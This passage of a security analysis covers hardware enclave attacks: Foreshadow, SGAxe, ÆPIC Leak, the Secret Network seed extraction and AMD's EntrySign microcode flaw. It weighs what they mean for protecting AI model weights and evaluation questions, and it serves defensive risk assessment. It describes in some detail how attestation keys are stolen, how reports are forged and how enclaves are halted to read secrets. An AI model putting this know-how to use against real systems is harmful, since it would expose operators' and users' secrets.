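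Earlier attacks on SGX had relied on weaknesses in the enclave's code, so Intel could tell programmers to write better enclaves. The Foreshadow attack, by Van Bulck and colleagues, needed no such weakness and extracted full cryptographic keys from enclaves that Intel's experts had written and vetted.

Intel then investigated the cause and found that the problem extended beyond SGX. A malicious virtual machine could potentially read other customers' data on the same cloud server. The fix required changes to operating systems and hypervisors, and new microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor.

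### Why the attestation key was worth more than the data

An Intel program called the quoting enclave signs SGX's attestation reports. It stores the machine's attestation key on disk, encrypted with a second key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip. Van Bulck and colleagues used Foreshadow to read the second key from the quoting enclave's memory, then used it to decrypt the attestation key.

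Stealing the data in one enclave harms the owner of that data, but a stolen attestation key endangers people whose data has never been on the compromised machine. With the key, an attacker can write and sign a report for any program and send it from a computer with no protection. Van Bulck and colleagues did this, and Intel's attestation service accepted their forgeries.

With a forged report, an attacker could collect a developer's decryption key or an evaluator's questions. Reviewing the enclave's source code would not protect either side, because the attacker never has to run that code.

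In *SGAxe* (2020), van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin made the same point using an attestation key taken from a different Intel processor. They signed a report whose program hash field contained the words "This enclave should not be trusted". The report also included part of a nursery rhyme. Intel's attestation server returned "OK". They then used the key on a laptop-class machine that had been failing attestation because of a flaw in its graphics hardware, and Intel's server accepted it as the other, trusted computer.

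### One key for millions of chips

Intel's group signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, made the theft worse. Each chip has its own private key, but anyone checking a signature learns only that some chip in the group made it. This stopped online services from identifying a computer by its processor, but it also kept them from telling which key an attacker had stolen.

In the scheme's fully anonymous mode, nobody can tell whether two reports came from the same chip. According to van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, one stolen key is therefore enough to forge reports for a whole group of millions of processors. They give the example of Town Crier, a service that uses enclaves to supply outside data to blockchain programs. A cautious customer might ask several enclaves the same question and take the majority answer, but an attacker with one key could pose as all of them and decide that answer.

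Van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin add that Intel did not recommend the anonymous mode by default. In the alternative mode, a service can tell when reports come from the same chip, so an attacker can no longer make one chip look like many. A developer who has dealt with a particular machine before can also tell that a forged report comes from a different one. But a developer seeing a chip for the first time still doesn't know whether it is in a guarded data centre or in the attacker's possession.

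Intel can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft, so a careful thief could use one for a long time. Van Bulck and colleagues say that Foreshadow leaves no traces in typical log files, and that an attacker with full control of the machine could probably alter the logs anyway.

Newer attestation reports reduce this danger. According to ANSSI, a report can contain a unique identifier from the manufacturer. A developer could list the processors in the data centre it has hired and reject reports from any others. A key stolen from an old second-hand machine would then be useless. The list would not protect against the data centre's operator, who could steal a key from an approved processor.

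### The record after Foreshadow

Most of the table below draws on *SoK* (also known as SGX.Fail), a 2024 survey of SGX attacks by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues. The last row comes from Unmitigated Risk.

| Year | Attack | How it works | Access the attacker needs | What it exposes | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | Reads the level-one cache through discarded work | An ordinary program; administrator rights to read everything | All enclave memory, including the attestation key | Microcode, and no second program sharing the core |
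| 2019 | Plundervolt | Lowers the processor's voltage until it makes errors | Administrator rights | Encryption keys | Microcode that blocks software control of the voltage |
| 2020 | Load Value Injection | Slips the attacker's data into the enclave's discarded work | Control of the host | Enclave memory and keys, if the enclave's code has a suitable weak point | Programmers recompile the enclave with extra barriers |
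| 2020 | CacheOut and SGAxe | Pushes enclave data out of the cache into a buffer that leaks | Administrator rights | All enclave memory, including the attestation key | Microcode |
| 2020 | PLATYPUS | Infers secrets from the processor's power readings | Access to those readings | Encryption keys and the path a program takes | Microcode that restricts the readings |
| 2021 | VoltPillager | Lowers the voltage from outside the processor | Physical access | Encryption keys | None, since Intel considers it out of scope |
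| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | Reads leftover data from the interrupt controller | Administrator rights | Enclave memory, including the attestation key | Microcode |
| 2023 | Downfall | Reads leftover data from the registers that encryption code often uses | A program on the same processor | Encryption keys and other data in those registers | Microcode, but none for the oldest SGX chips |
| 2026 | Extraction of the SGX Global Wrapping Key | Runs unauthorised microcode on Intel's Gemini Lake chips | Ability to load that microcode | A root key fixed in the hardware | None possible, since the key is permanent |

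These attacks work in very different ways. Foreshadow reads the encryption key from the cache. In Plundervolt, as defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs* explains, the attacker uses a software control for the processor's voltage and frequency to cause errors in an enclave's calculations, and can then work out the key by comparing faulty results with correct ones.

CacheOut defeated one of Intel's earlier fixes. Several attacks had read data left in small buffers inside the processor, so Intel had the processor overwrite those buffers whenever it switched between programs. In CacheOut, the attacker waits until the processor has overwritten the buffers, then fills the cache with other data. This pushes the enclave's data out of the cache through one of the buffers, where the attacker can read it.

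Van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin tried this on a fully updated machine that Intel's server rated as trustworthy. They first used administrator rights to turn on a processor feature that operating systems normally disable, which a hostile host could also do. They targeted the quoting enclave, which erases the key they wanted immediately after using it. To stop it before then, they blocked access to selected pages of its code, which made it halt at each function of interest. Once the key was in memory, they kept the enclave halted and read the key. The final halt was in code that Intel had just added to protect enclaves from Load Value Injection.

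The researchers recovered an average of 148.6 of the 176 bytes that the encryption routine derives from the key. Known formulas relate all 176 bytes, so an ordinary laptop could correct the errors and find the key within seconds.

ÆPIC Leak is a simpler attack that does not involve transient execution. Every processor core has an interrupt controller, which handles signals that interrupt the core's work. Software reads the controller's settings as if they were locations in memory, but some of those locations have no defined purpose. *ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) showed that certain Intel processors returned old data when software read these undefined locations. The data came from a queue between two levels of the cache and could include an enclave's secrets. An attacker could obtain it reliably without timing anything, even when no second program shared the core.

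Most owners of ordinary computers could ignore ÆPIC Leak, because only an administrator can read those locations. Borrello and colleagues point out that this restriction doesn't protect people who use SGX to keep data from an administrator. The same applies to CacheOut and Plundervolt. A cloud operator already has the rights these attacks require, and so does an intruder who has taken over the operator's host remotely. Among the attacks before 2026 in the table, only VoltPillager requires physical access to the machine.

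### Flaws in the chip and leaks in the program

A programmer's only defense against Foreshadow, CacheOut or ÆPIC Leak was to refuse to use unpatched machines. Other leaks depend on how the enclave's program uses memory. Even if the chip hides the data, the host may learn which parts of memory the program reads, and this pattern can reveal a secret.

If a program reads one page of memory when a bit of a key is 0 and another when it is 1, a host that sees which pages are read can work out the key without decrypting anything. The SGX.Fail survey lists methods that reveal accesses to blocks of 4 kilobytes, 64 bytes and even 4 bytes. In the CopyCat attack, the host repeatedly interrupts the enclave and counts the instructions it executes, which let researchers recover a signing key from a single run.

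Intel's position, which van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin quote, was that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer". The usual advice is to write constant-time code, which takes the same steps and reads the same locations whatever the secret is. This works well for short encryption routines. For larger programs, programmers can use techniques that hide memory access patterns, but van Schaik and colleagues conclude in their survey that no available tool solves the problem adequately. Some tools protect only cryptographic code, while others apply to few programs or slow them down too much. Intel has added AEX-Notify, a feature that lets an enclave respond when the host interrupts it, which van Schaik and colleagues consider promising.

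Load Value Injection exploits a weakness in the processor, but Intel asked programmers to rebuild their enclaves with instructions that stop speculative execution at dangerous points. Intel cannot check remotely whether they did. A newer version of its attestation service therefore reports that affected machines may need more software hardening, and the developer has to decide whether to accept them. The messaging app Signal accepted machines with this warning.

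Leaks through memory access are a serious problem for an evaluator with secret questions. A language model's tokenizer turns text into numbers by looking up pieces of words in a table, so the entries it reads depend on the text. In 2026, according to Unmitigated Risk, researchers used an attack called TDXRay to reconstruct prompts word for word from encrypted TDX machines by watching the tokenizer's use of the cache, without breaking any encryption. Such an attack could expose an evaluator's questions even if the evaluator had checked the attestation report and encrypted every question.

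The weights are probably safer from this kind of leak. In a simple model, the main calculations read every weight in the same order whatever its value, so the order reveals little about the numbers. More complicated models use only some of their weights for each piece of text, so the host might learn which group of weights the model used and something about the text, but that reveals far less than the weights themselves. A developer and an evaluator assessing the same enclave should therefore worry about different attacks.

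### Why a thief would go for the key

Suppose an attacker can read 10 kilobytes a second from an enclave that contains a terabyte of weights. The time required is the amount of data divided by the rate:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁴ bytes per second = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years.

The key that decrypts the weights file may be only 32 bytes long, which the attacker could read in 3.2 milliseconds at the same rate. The cloud operator probably already has the encrypted file, so it would need only the key to steal the weights.

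The assumed rate of 10 kilobytes a second may be too high. *ÆPIC Leak* describes extracting several kinds of key, including attestation keys, "within a few seconds". Taking three seconds to extract 176 bytes of key material would average about 60 bytes a second. That figure includes the time spent preparing the attack, so the leak itself may be faster. *SGAxe* reports the accuracy of its reads but not a rate in bytes per second. Stealing a key therefore takes seconds rather than milliseconds, but it is still far easier than stealing the weights.

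| Leak rate | 32-byte key | 4-gigabyte model | 1-terabyte model | 1-terabyte model, leaked from 1,000 machines at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bytes a second | 0.5 seconds | 2 years | 530 years | 6 months |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 milliseconds | 5 days | 3.2 years | 28 hours |

A model's size protects it less than the terabyte example suggests. A small model could leak in days at the assumed rate. A large model split across many machines could also leak quickly if the attacker read a different part on each machine, although few evaluations will use a thousand machines.

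Errors make it harder to steal weights directly. In the SGAxe experiment, about 84 per cent of the bytes were read correctly. If each weight is two bytes and errors are independent, only about 71 per cent of the weights would be correct on the first reading. An attacker can repair errors in an encryption key by using the formulas that connect its parts, but no such formulas connect the weights, so the attacker would have to read them repeatedly.

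Protecting the key is the first priority, but it may not be enough to keep the weights safe. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft, which extracts model weights through a ciphertext side channel, meaning that the attacker studies how encrypted memory changes without decrypting it.

Some common defences protect a key much less than they protect weights. A company might limit how much data can leave a server, so that copying a terabyte would take months and attract attention, but a 32-byte key fits in any small message. The enclave should also erase the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, but the quoting enclave was also designed to erase its own key after use, and van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin froze it before it could finish.

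An attestation key is even more useful to a thief than a decryption key, which opens only one weights file. With a working attestation key, the thief can request the keys to other files, including files belonging to developers who have never used the compromised machine.

### Does the record predict more breaks?

Defenders of enclaves can reasonably say that a long list of attacks partly reflects how many researchers have looked for them. A design that nobody had studied would have no known attacks but might be much less secure. Each published attack also gives the manufacturer something to fix. Anjuna, which sells enclave software, quotes the Foreshadow researchers as saying that they exploited an error in how Intel built the chip and that the architecture of SGX was still sound.

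The survey's list of affected processors supports part of this defence. Intel's repairs worked in its 2021 Rocket Lake chips, which were immune to Foreshadow and to six other flaws that researchers had published in 2019 and 2020. But Rocket Lake was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, Downfall and a third new flaw that exposed keys. ÆPIC Leak did not affect the older chips in the survey, so Intel had introduced at least one new flaw in its newer processors.

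Unmitigated Risk argues that attacks on SGX were a predictable result of how it was used, not just of individual mistakes. Intel designed SGX mainly for tasks such as protecting films on a home computer, but cloud companies later used it on servers that many customers share. On those servers, an enclave shares caches and other parts of the processor with programs that may be hostile. This argument explains leaks through timing and memory access well, but it is less convincing for ÆPIC Leak, in which the processor returned data it should have cleared.

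It is less clear how far SGX's record applies to newer enclaves. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP were designed for cloud servers and don't have the same weaknesses as the first version of SGX. But they still share hardware with the host, and researchers have kept finding problems. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp in 2023, which used software to break SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and TDXdown in 2024, which let a host step through a program in a TDX virtual machine and count its instructions. StackWarp followed in January 2026 and affected AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. TDX also depends partly on SGX, because Intel uses an SGX quoting enclave to sign TDX reports.

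Newer enclaves differ from SGX in their details, but they do not yet have a clean security record. ANSSI says that researchers have regularly circumvented confidential computing over the past ten years and that users cannot fully trust it. Its advice to use enclaves as an extra layer of protection is reasonable for ordinary business data, but a frontier model is a much more attractive target.

Dark Reading's *Foreshadow, SGX & the Failure of Trusted Execution* points out that such attacks are hard to design but can be quite easy to use once someone has written the code. This weakens the common defence that they are laboratory work. Finding Foreshadow took two teams of specialists, and small changes in their code could make the attack fail, but later attackers do not have to repeat the research. Van Bulck and colleagues added basic support for Foreshadow-type attacks to SGX-Step, a free set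 of tools for attacking enclaves, so that others could learn from it.

Researchers have also broken products in commercial use. The SGX.Fail survey extracted the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain whose founders had said that most enclave attacks happened in research labs. The survey also attacked PowerDVD, then the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. PowerDVD accepted machines with known, unpatched flaws, so the researchers could use old methods such as Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from those machines. They then extracted the keys that decrypt the discs.

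The targets were real, but the attackers were researchers who told the companies what they had done, so these attacks are not evidence that criminals or governments have stolen secrets from enclaves. A lack of reported thefts would not be strong evidence of safety either, because an attack like Foreshadow leaves few traces.

The disclosure dates give a rough idea of the risk to a particular evaluation. Intel learned of Foreshadow in early January 2018, and its first microcode fixes date from the second quarter. It learned of CacheOut in October 2019 and scheduled the fix for 9 June 2020, more than four months after the researchers published their first results. So for at least ten of the twenty-nine months between January 2018 and June 2020, someone outside Intel could read SGX enclaves on machines with the latest updates. That counts only two attacks, starting from the day the researchers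 reported each one. The flaws were in the chips before then, and a hostile government that found them would have had no reason to tell Intel.

A developer can reduce the exposure by releasing the key only during the test and refusing all requests afterwards. A thief then needs an attack that works during the test, rather than at any time while the model is still valuable. This doesn't help if someone has already stolen a key, so the developer also needs to know which processors it is dealing with and who can reach them.

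## Secret Network and what a patch cannot undo

Secret Network is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers, called nodes, keep together, and it relies on SGX for its users' privacy. On most blockchains anyone can read every payment, but Secret Network's users encrypt theirs, and only the enclaves on the nodes can decrypt them. The network launched its private applications in September 2020, and by October 2022 its coins were worth about $150 million.

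Every enclave held the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, and derived its keys from it. According to Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation*, the seed had stayed the same since the network began, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt the whole history. The key to an encrypted weights file is similar, since a few bytes are enough to decrypt the whole file, and they work on every copy.

### How researchers obtained the master key

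To join the network, a computer sent an attestation report. An existing node checked the program's hash in the report and confirmed that Intel's attestation service accepted the machine, then encrypted the seed for the new computer's enclave. That enclave sealed the seed, encrypting it with a key that only an approved enclave on that processor can derive, and saved it to disk so that the node could restart without repeating attestation.

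ÆPIC Leak, published on 9 August 2022, described a flaw that lets an administrator read leftover enclave data from certain Intel chips. Secret Network's members believed they were safe because the network's documentation required a type of server on which nobody had shown the attack. But Van Schaik and colleagues found that Intel's Rocket Lake server chips were also vulnerable, and that the network accepted machines that were not servers.

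The researchers bought a Rocket Lake server, registered it as a node and received a sealed copy of the seed. Intel had known about the ÆPIC Leak flaw since December 2021, but its attestation service still rated the unpatched server as trusted. The researchers then halted the enclave and used the flaw, in much the same way as the SGAxe attack, to narrow the key for the sealed file to ten candidates, one of which opened it. The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) quotes Andrew Miller, one of the researchers, as saying they "ended up finding the master decryption key for the whole network".

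The researchers decrypted only their own transactions and a private image they had made for the purpose, and then destroyed the network's keys. The seed could have revealed every user's balances and transfers since the start. It would not have let them steal or create coins, because the blockchain's ownership rules do not depend on SGX.

Most of the following dates come from the researchers' web page on the attack (SGX.Fail, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*) and a notice by Secret Network (2022).

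| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers of ÆPIC Leak tell Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | They publish the flaw |
| 3 October 2022 | Researchers tell SCRT Labs, the company that develops Secret Network |
| 4 October 2022 | SCRT Labs stops all new machines from joining |
| 2 November 2022 | The network ejects vulnerable nodes and readmits unaffected types of machine |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel stops trusting some unpatched machines |
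| January 2023 | Intel does the same for popular servers and desktops |

The network also needed a new seed, which it introduced in version 1.7. Upgrade proposals date version 1.6 to mid-December 2022 (Secret Network, 2022) and version 1.9 to mid-May 2023 (Secret Network, 2023), so the change came between those dates. Until then, a thief with the old seed could have read new transactions as well as past ones.

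### A theft that can wait

SGX.Fail divides the attack into two phases. First, the attacker joins the network with a vulnerable machine and receives a sealed copy of the seed. Joining took no more skill than following the instructions for new members, and affected PCs were cheap and easy to buy. Then the attacker extracts the seed from the sealed copy, which requires expertise but no further contact with the network.

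Only the first phase of the attack, joining the network, had a deadline. Anyone who joined in the 56 days between 9 August and 4 October 2022 could break the seal years later. Honest members with vulnerable machines had also completed the first phase without meaning to, and any of them could later decide to finish the attack.

Secret Network was confident that nobody had leaked any data. Its developers found that only about 20 vulnerable machines had joined the network since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and they traced nearly all the others to known participants. But SGX.Fail says nobody can know whether someone had already carried out the attack.

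The researchers have the stronger argument. An attacker could have used an unaffected node to prepare a sealed copy for a vulnerable machine without leaving any record on the blockchain. Knowing who owned a machine doesn't show whether the owner did this. SCRT Labs called this attack theoretically possible but implausible, without giving a reason. It also had the ejected nodes delete their secrets, but a software upgrade can't delete a copy of a file that the owner has already put on another disk.

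SGX.Fail adds that customers who rented a node from a cloud company could not have carried out the attack, but the company's administrators plausibly could have. A developer who sends weights to a rented enclave faces a similar risk, because the people best placed to keep a copy work for the operator.

### How a vendor restores trust

Trusted computing base recovery is the vendor's procedure for making machines trustworthy again after a break. For the SGX machines in this case, it worked as follows:

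1. Intel writes microcode that closes the flaw and gives it a higher security version number.
2. The makers of servers and motherboards test the microcode and build it into a firmware update for each product.
3. The machine's operator installs the firmware and restarts. The processor then derives keys that depend on the version number. It can derive keys for its current version and earlier ones, but not for later ones, so an unpatched machine cannot imitate a patched one.
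4. Intel issues certificates for the new version and publishes verification data that marks older versions as out of date.
5. The verifier, who may be a developer deciding whether to release a key, fetches the new data and refuses reports from unpatched machines.

Each step can take months, and different companies control them.

| Stage | Who controls it | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| From private warning to publication | Intel and the discoverers | 247 days for ÆPIC Leak |
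| From publication to a firmware update | Makers of servers and motherboards | A median of 52 days over six earlier flaws, from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo |
| Installing the update | The machine's operator | Up to the operator |
| From publication to rejection of unpatched machines | Intel | 112 days for some machines after ÆPIC Leak, and about five months for popular servers and desktops |
| From Intel's first new data to its default data | Intel, unless the verifier changes a setting | 12 months under Intel's newer policy |

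The firmware figures come from van Schaik and colleagues, who collected every update they could find from six manufacturers. They assumed that every product that could get a patch had received one by the end of the survey, so the true delays are probably longer. But the survey covers ordinary commercial products, and a large cloud company may update its own servers faster.

Operating systems can deliver microcode much faster. Microsoft released fixes for three of the six flaws within a week of publication. But on these machines the operating system loads the microcode after the processor has derived its keys, so the fix doesn't restore the machine's trusted status. Intel has since added a way for operating systems to raise the version number on machines that use its newer attestation system. Operators of those machines no longer have to wait for the motherboard maker, but they still have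 to install the fix.

### Why a verifier goes on accepting vulnerable machines

Intel could have marked the vulnerable machines as out of date on the day ÆPIC Leak became public. Intel delays this step to give manufacturers and operators time to update, because rejecting every unpatched machine at once would shut down services whose owners have no patch to install. In this case it originally planned to wait until 7 March 2023, almost seven months after publication. Van Schaik and colleagues say Intel chose an earlier date only after they reported their findings.

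A verifier can also keep accepting unpatched machines by using the default setting. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice posted by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, describes two sets of verification data for both SGX and TDX. The "early" set changes when a recovery begins, typically soon after Intel has published the fix. The "standard" set, which is the default, changes 12 months later. Intel began one such recovery for "early" users on 12 August 2025, so verifiers using the default could have kept accepting unpatched machines until about August 2026.

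The same choice affects old chips. Once a product's servicing period ends, Intel stops looking for flaws in it and fixing them. The product's attestation reports also stop getting a positive result, but Intel promises this only to verifiers who ask for the newest data.

The strict setting can also go wrong. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel admits that Intel's service mistakenly required a firmware update for machines that should have needed only a simpler microcode update. Such an error might delay an evaluation by days or weeks. But accepting a vulnerable machine could let someone steal the developer's weights, so a developer should use the "early" data and tolerate occasional false alarms.

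Some companies knowingly accept vulnerable machines. CyberLink did so with its disc player PowerDVD because most people will not update their firmware to watch a film. Using an attestation key from one such computer, van Schaik and colleagues ran CyberLink's enclave as an ordinary program and received the disc keys from CyberLink's server. They then played a protected disc on a Linux computer that was not running SGX.

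They advise CyberLink to give small groups of customers different keys, so that it can cancel one group's key when a pirated film appears. Cancelling a key protects films that studios release afterwards, but not films that someone has already copied.

CyberLink's commercial reason for accepting old machines hardly applies to model weights. CyberLink has many customers who own their computers, whereas a developer arranging an evaluation needs only a few machines for a few weeks and can wait until the operator has patched them.

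### Old enclaves on patched machines

Trusted computing base recovery deals with flaws in the processor and its firmware, but not in the developer's program. If the developer replaces a flawed program but leaves its hash on the list of programs that may receive the key, a dishonest operator can start the old version on a fully patched machine, request the key and use the old flaw to read it.

Sealed files can create the same problem without any request to the developer. SGX lets a program seal a file so that it can be opened either by that exact program only or by any enclave the same developer has signed. CyberLink chose the second option for its disc keys. This lets a new version read the old version's files, but one flawed program with the developer's signature may then be enough to open them.

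Secret Network later tied its secrets to the exact hash of one approved program. This made emergency replacements difficult, because a replacement program has a different hash and cannot read the old secrets. The network therefore let 11 of 25 named members approve a replacement, after which the old program gives it the keys. SCRT Labs chose a varied group to make collusion unlikely, but any 11 members could approve a program that gives the keys away.

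A developer who controls key release can avoid this arrangement by approving a new program directly and removing the old program's hash from the list at the same time. But removing the hash only stops future key requests. If the old program has already sealed a key on the operator's disk, the removal does not stop the operator from starting that program.

### Stored keys and encrypted weights

An operator can copy an encrypted weights file as soon as it arrives and keep it in the hope of decrypting it later. Whether a future break of the enclave would help the operator depends largely on what happened to the key.

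If the enclave sealed the key to disk, the operator can keep the file, the sealed key and the machine, wait for someone to publish a new flaw in that processor, and not install the patch. Even an operator that has installed the patch may be able to remove it, because the processor reloads its microcode at every start and the operator controls the firmware. Developers will refuse to send new secrets to an unpatched machine, but the operator already has the sealed key on disk. In *SGAxe*, van Schaik and colleagues opened the quoting enclave's sealed storage with a single attack.

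A flaw discovered later does less harm if the key was only ever in the enclave's memory. The operator may have recorded the encrypted message that delivered the key, but decrypting it takes a private key that the enclave generated for the session and then erased. The operator cannot use a flaw discovered after the erasure to recover that private key from the processor. The operator would have needed to break the enclave during the session or save a copy of its memory that could be decrypted later.

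Secret Network sealed its seed because its nodes had to survive restarts for years. In a two-week evaluation, the enclave can request the key again after a restart instead of sealing it. The developer should encrypt the weights with a new key for each evaluation and destroy every copy of that key afterwards, so that someone who later steals an attestation key can't use it to obtain the decryption key.

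This advice is hard to reconcile with the strictest standard for protecting weights. RAND's two highest security levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, call for a key that never leaves the enclave. But to keep the key through a restart, the enclave must store it outside memory, and a later break in the enclave's security might expose it. For a short evaluation, losing the key at every restart is probably safer.

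Evaluators face the same problem with their questions, but many can write new ones if a benchmark leaks and stop using the old ones. A developer whose weights leak cannot withdraw the stolen copy by training a new model, and an institute cannot withdraw dangerous knowledge that its leaked questions reveal.

### A rough estimate of the exposure

A simple formula shows how the risk grows with time:

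P = 1 − exp(−λpT)

*P* is the probability of at least one theft. λ is the number of usable breaks that appear in a year, *p* is the chance that an attacker holds a given break and can reach the machine, and *T* is the number of years the weights are exposed. The product λp is the yearly rate of breaks that endanger these weights. If such breaks arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none in *T* years is exp(−λpT).

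All the values in this table are assumptions.

| Assumptions | Two weeks | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, p = 0.05 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| λ = 4, p = 0.05 | 0.8% | 18.1% | 45.1% |
| λ = 1, p = 0.5 | 1.9% | 39.3% | 77.7% |

One break a year is a reasonable guess for λ. Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak all exposed attestation keys, so there were three such breaks in the five years from 2018 to 2022, or 0.6 a year. The count is higher if it includes less powerful attacks. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) lists three newly added attacks in its revision notes for the January 2024 edition and four for the February 2025 edition, but not all of them would give an attacker a key to the weights.

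The value of *p* is much harder to defend. Nobody knows who has found unpublished flaws, and an attacker who knows of one would probably save it for a target as valuable as a frontier model. If the operator is the attacker, it can certainly reach the machine, so a *p* of 0.05 may be far too low.

The formula also counts only breaks that arrive after the session starts. An attacker may have one already. Two SGX flaws alone left fully updated machines open, to someone outside Intel, for at least ten of the twenty-nine months from January 2018. If a usable flaw exists about a third of the time, and the attacker has the same 5 per cent chance of holding it and reaching the machine, the risk on the first day is *q* = 10/29 × 0.05, or about 1.7 per cent. The formula becomes:

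P = 1 − (1 − q) × exp(−λpT)

With λ = 1 and *p* = 0.05, two weeks of exposure now carry a risk of 1.9 per cent, and a year carries 6.5 per cent. Under the original formula, a two-week session is about 25 times safer than a year of exposure. Including the initial risk reduces that to about three and a half times. Short sessions are still worth having, but they give little protection against an attacker who is ready before the session starts.

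The error is larger if the operator keeps the encrypted weights and a sealed key, because the weights remain exposed after the evaluation ends. A two-week test might then carry as much risk as three or more years of exposure, and a developer who entered two weeks for *T* would badly underestimate that risk.

The formula also treats breaks as independent, but one flaw can affect every machine of the same type. Suppose a developer places ten models in ten data centres for a year. If the risks are independent, with λ = 1 and *p* = 0.05 for each, the chance of losing at least one model is 39 per cent. If all ten use the same processor and face the same attacker, that chance could be as low as 5 per cent, but an attacker who succeeded would probably take all ten. The average number of stolen models is the same in both cases. Spreading models across several operators protects against a single dishonest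 operator, but not against a flaw they all share.

AI systems that search for flaws could raise λ. If that led to four usable breaks a year instead of one, the one-year risk in the original formula would rise from 4.9 to 18.1 per cent. Intel took 112 days after the publication of ÆPIC Leak to reject even the first group of unpatched machines. Four repairs of that length add up to 448 days, so a new flaw would often appear before Intel had dealt with the last one. Intel could use the same AI systems to find flaws before it sells a chip, which would lower λ for new processors. But finding flaws sooner would not make motherboard makers test firmware faster or make operators install it.

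### Ageing weights, smaller models and new keys

A developer may reply that stolen weights lose value as better models appear. Suppose an attacker has kept the machine, the encrypted file and a sealed key, and only has to wait for the next usable break. If the value of the weights falls at a steady rate δ, the thief can expect to get this share of their original value:

λ ÷ (λ + δ)

With one break a year and weights that lose half their value every year (δ ≈ 0.69), the share is 59 per cent. If the weights lose half their value every six months, the share is still 42 per cent, so ageing reduces the harm a stored copy can do but does not eliminate it.

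The danger from misuse may also fall more slowly than the commercial value. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it keeps that ability after its developer releases a better model. Safety measures may improve, but the thief can retrain the stolen model to remove its own safeguards.

Developers can also limit the loss by sending an older or smaller model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This works for testing the procedure or auditing that model. Such a model is a poor substitute when the evaluator wants to know what the most capable model can do, because it may lack the abilities that make the evaluation urgent.

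A new key can protect only what is encrypted with it. Secret Network's new seed protected later transactions, but van Schaik and colleagues advise treating every transaction under the old seed as compromised. Encrypting model weights again with a new key helps a developer even less because, unlike new transactions, the new file contains no new information. A thief who has the old file and the old key can already read the same weights.

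The developer can do more by limiting who can reach the machine, which lowers *p*. Secret Network moved in this direction over several years. When Intel's Downfall flaw became public in 2023, Secret Network (2023) passed an emergency upgrade in a one-day vote. It admitted only patched machines from the start and gave existing nodes one week to patch or move, rather than waiting for Intel to reject unpatched nodes.

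That approach requires a patch, and vendors do not patch every flaw. A later attack called WireTap let researchers with physical access to a server forge attestation reports and join Secret Network's test network. Intel considered such attacks out of scope. Secret Network had already stopped admitting new machines, drawn up a list of trusted nodes and changed the seed again.

Under a Secret Network upgrade proposal that followed, new nodes need approval by a members' vote unless they run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The network originally admitted anyone whose processor produced a good report. Now it also matters who has the machine, and for most new members the network relies on either a vote or Microsoft for that assurance.

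## AMD's microcode signature flaw and trust in closed firmware

Intel issued its repairs for the flaw that exposed Secret Network as microcode, which a processor should accept only from its manufacturer. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that its processors did not properly enforce this rule. Anyone with administrator rights on a server could load microcode that AMD had not approved, even if the server was running SEV-SNP. The flaw is known as EntrySign, and its effect on enclaves is catalogued as CVE-2024-56161.

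### The code beneath the enclave

Microcode breaks complex instructions into simpler steps that the processor's main cores can carry out. A manufacturer cannot change the circuits of a chip it has sold, so it fixes many mistakes by issuing new microcode. *EntrySign*, a talk by the Google team, describes microcode as running below the operating system, with "maximum control over the x86 core". The core works on decrypted data, so hostile microcode could read an enclave's secrets without breaking the memory encryption.

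AMD's server chips also contain a secure processor, a small separate computer with its own firmware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that this processor starts before the main cores, generates each virtual machine's encryption key, controls the machine's launch and signs its attestation reports. The hypervisor can send the secure processor commands but cannot read its internal state.

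*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) divides this code into four layers on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP.

| Layer | Where it runs | What it does | Can AMD replace it after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code in the chip | Secure processor | Reads the chip's root secret, then checks and loads the next layer | No |
| Bootloader | Secure processor | Prepares the hardware and loads the remaining firmware | Yes |
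| SEV firmware | Secure processor | Manages virtual machines and their keys, and signs reports | Yes |
| Microcode | Main cores | Controls how the cores carry out instructions | Yes |

AMD's microcode and secure processor firmware are closed source, and even companies that distribute the updates know little about them. Red Hat says in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility" into such files and mostly passes them on to customers.

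The researchers who found EntrySign also had trouble assessing AMD's fix. In January 2025, a computer maker mentioned the fix in its public release notes before AMD had announced the flaw. When asked whether an attacker could get around the fix by installing an older version, Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, said he wasn't sure yet because "this is the first time I've been allowed to see the patch". Outsiders have since learned more about AMD's microcode by exploiting the flaw. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes loading custom microcode on unpatched machines to study how AMD's microcode works.

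### A secret key from a public standard

AMD approves a microcode patch by computing a short fingerprint of it and signing the fingerprint. The processor recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with AMD's public key, which it also verifies by a fingerprint. An attacker who can make a different patch with the same fingerprint can therefore reuse AMD's signature.

A secure hash function makes it impractical to find two files with the same fingerprint. AMD instead used CMAC, a function that lets two parties who share a secret key check that nobody has altered a message. CMAC is secure against people who do not have the key, but anyone who has it can follow the calculation and adjust a file to produce the fingerprint they want.

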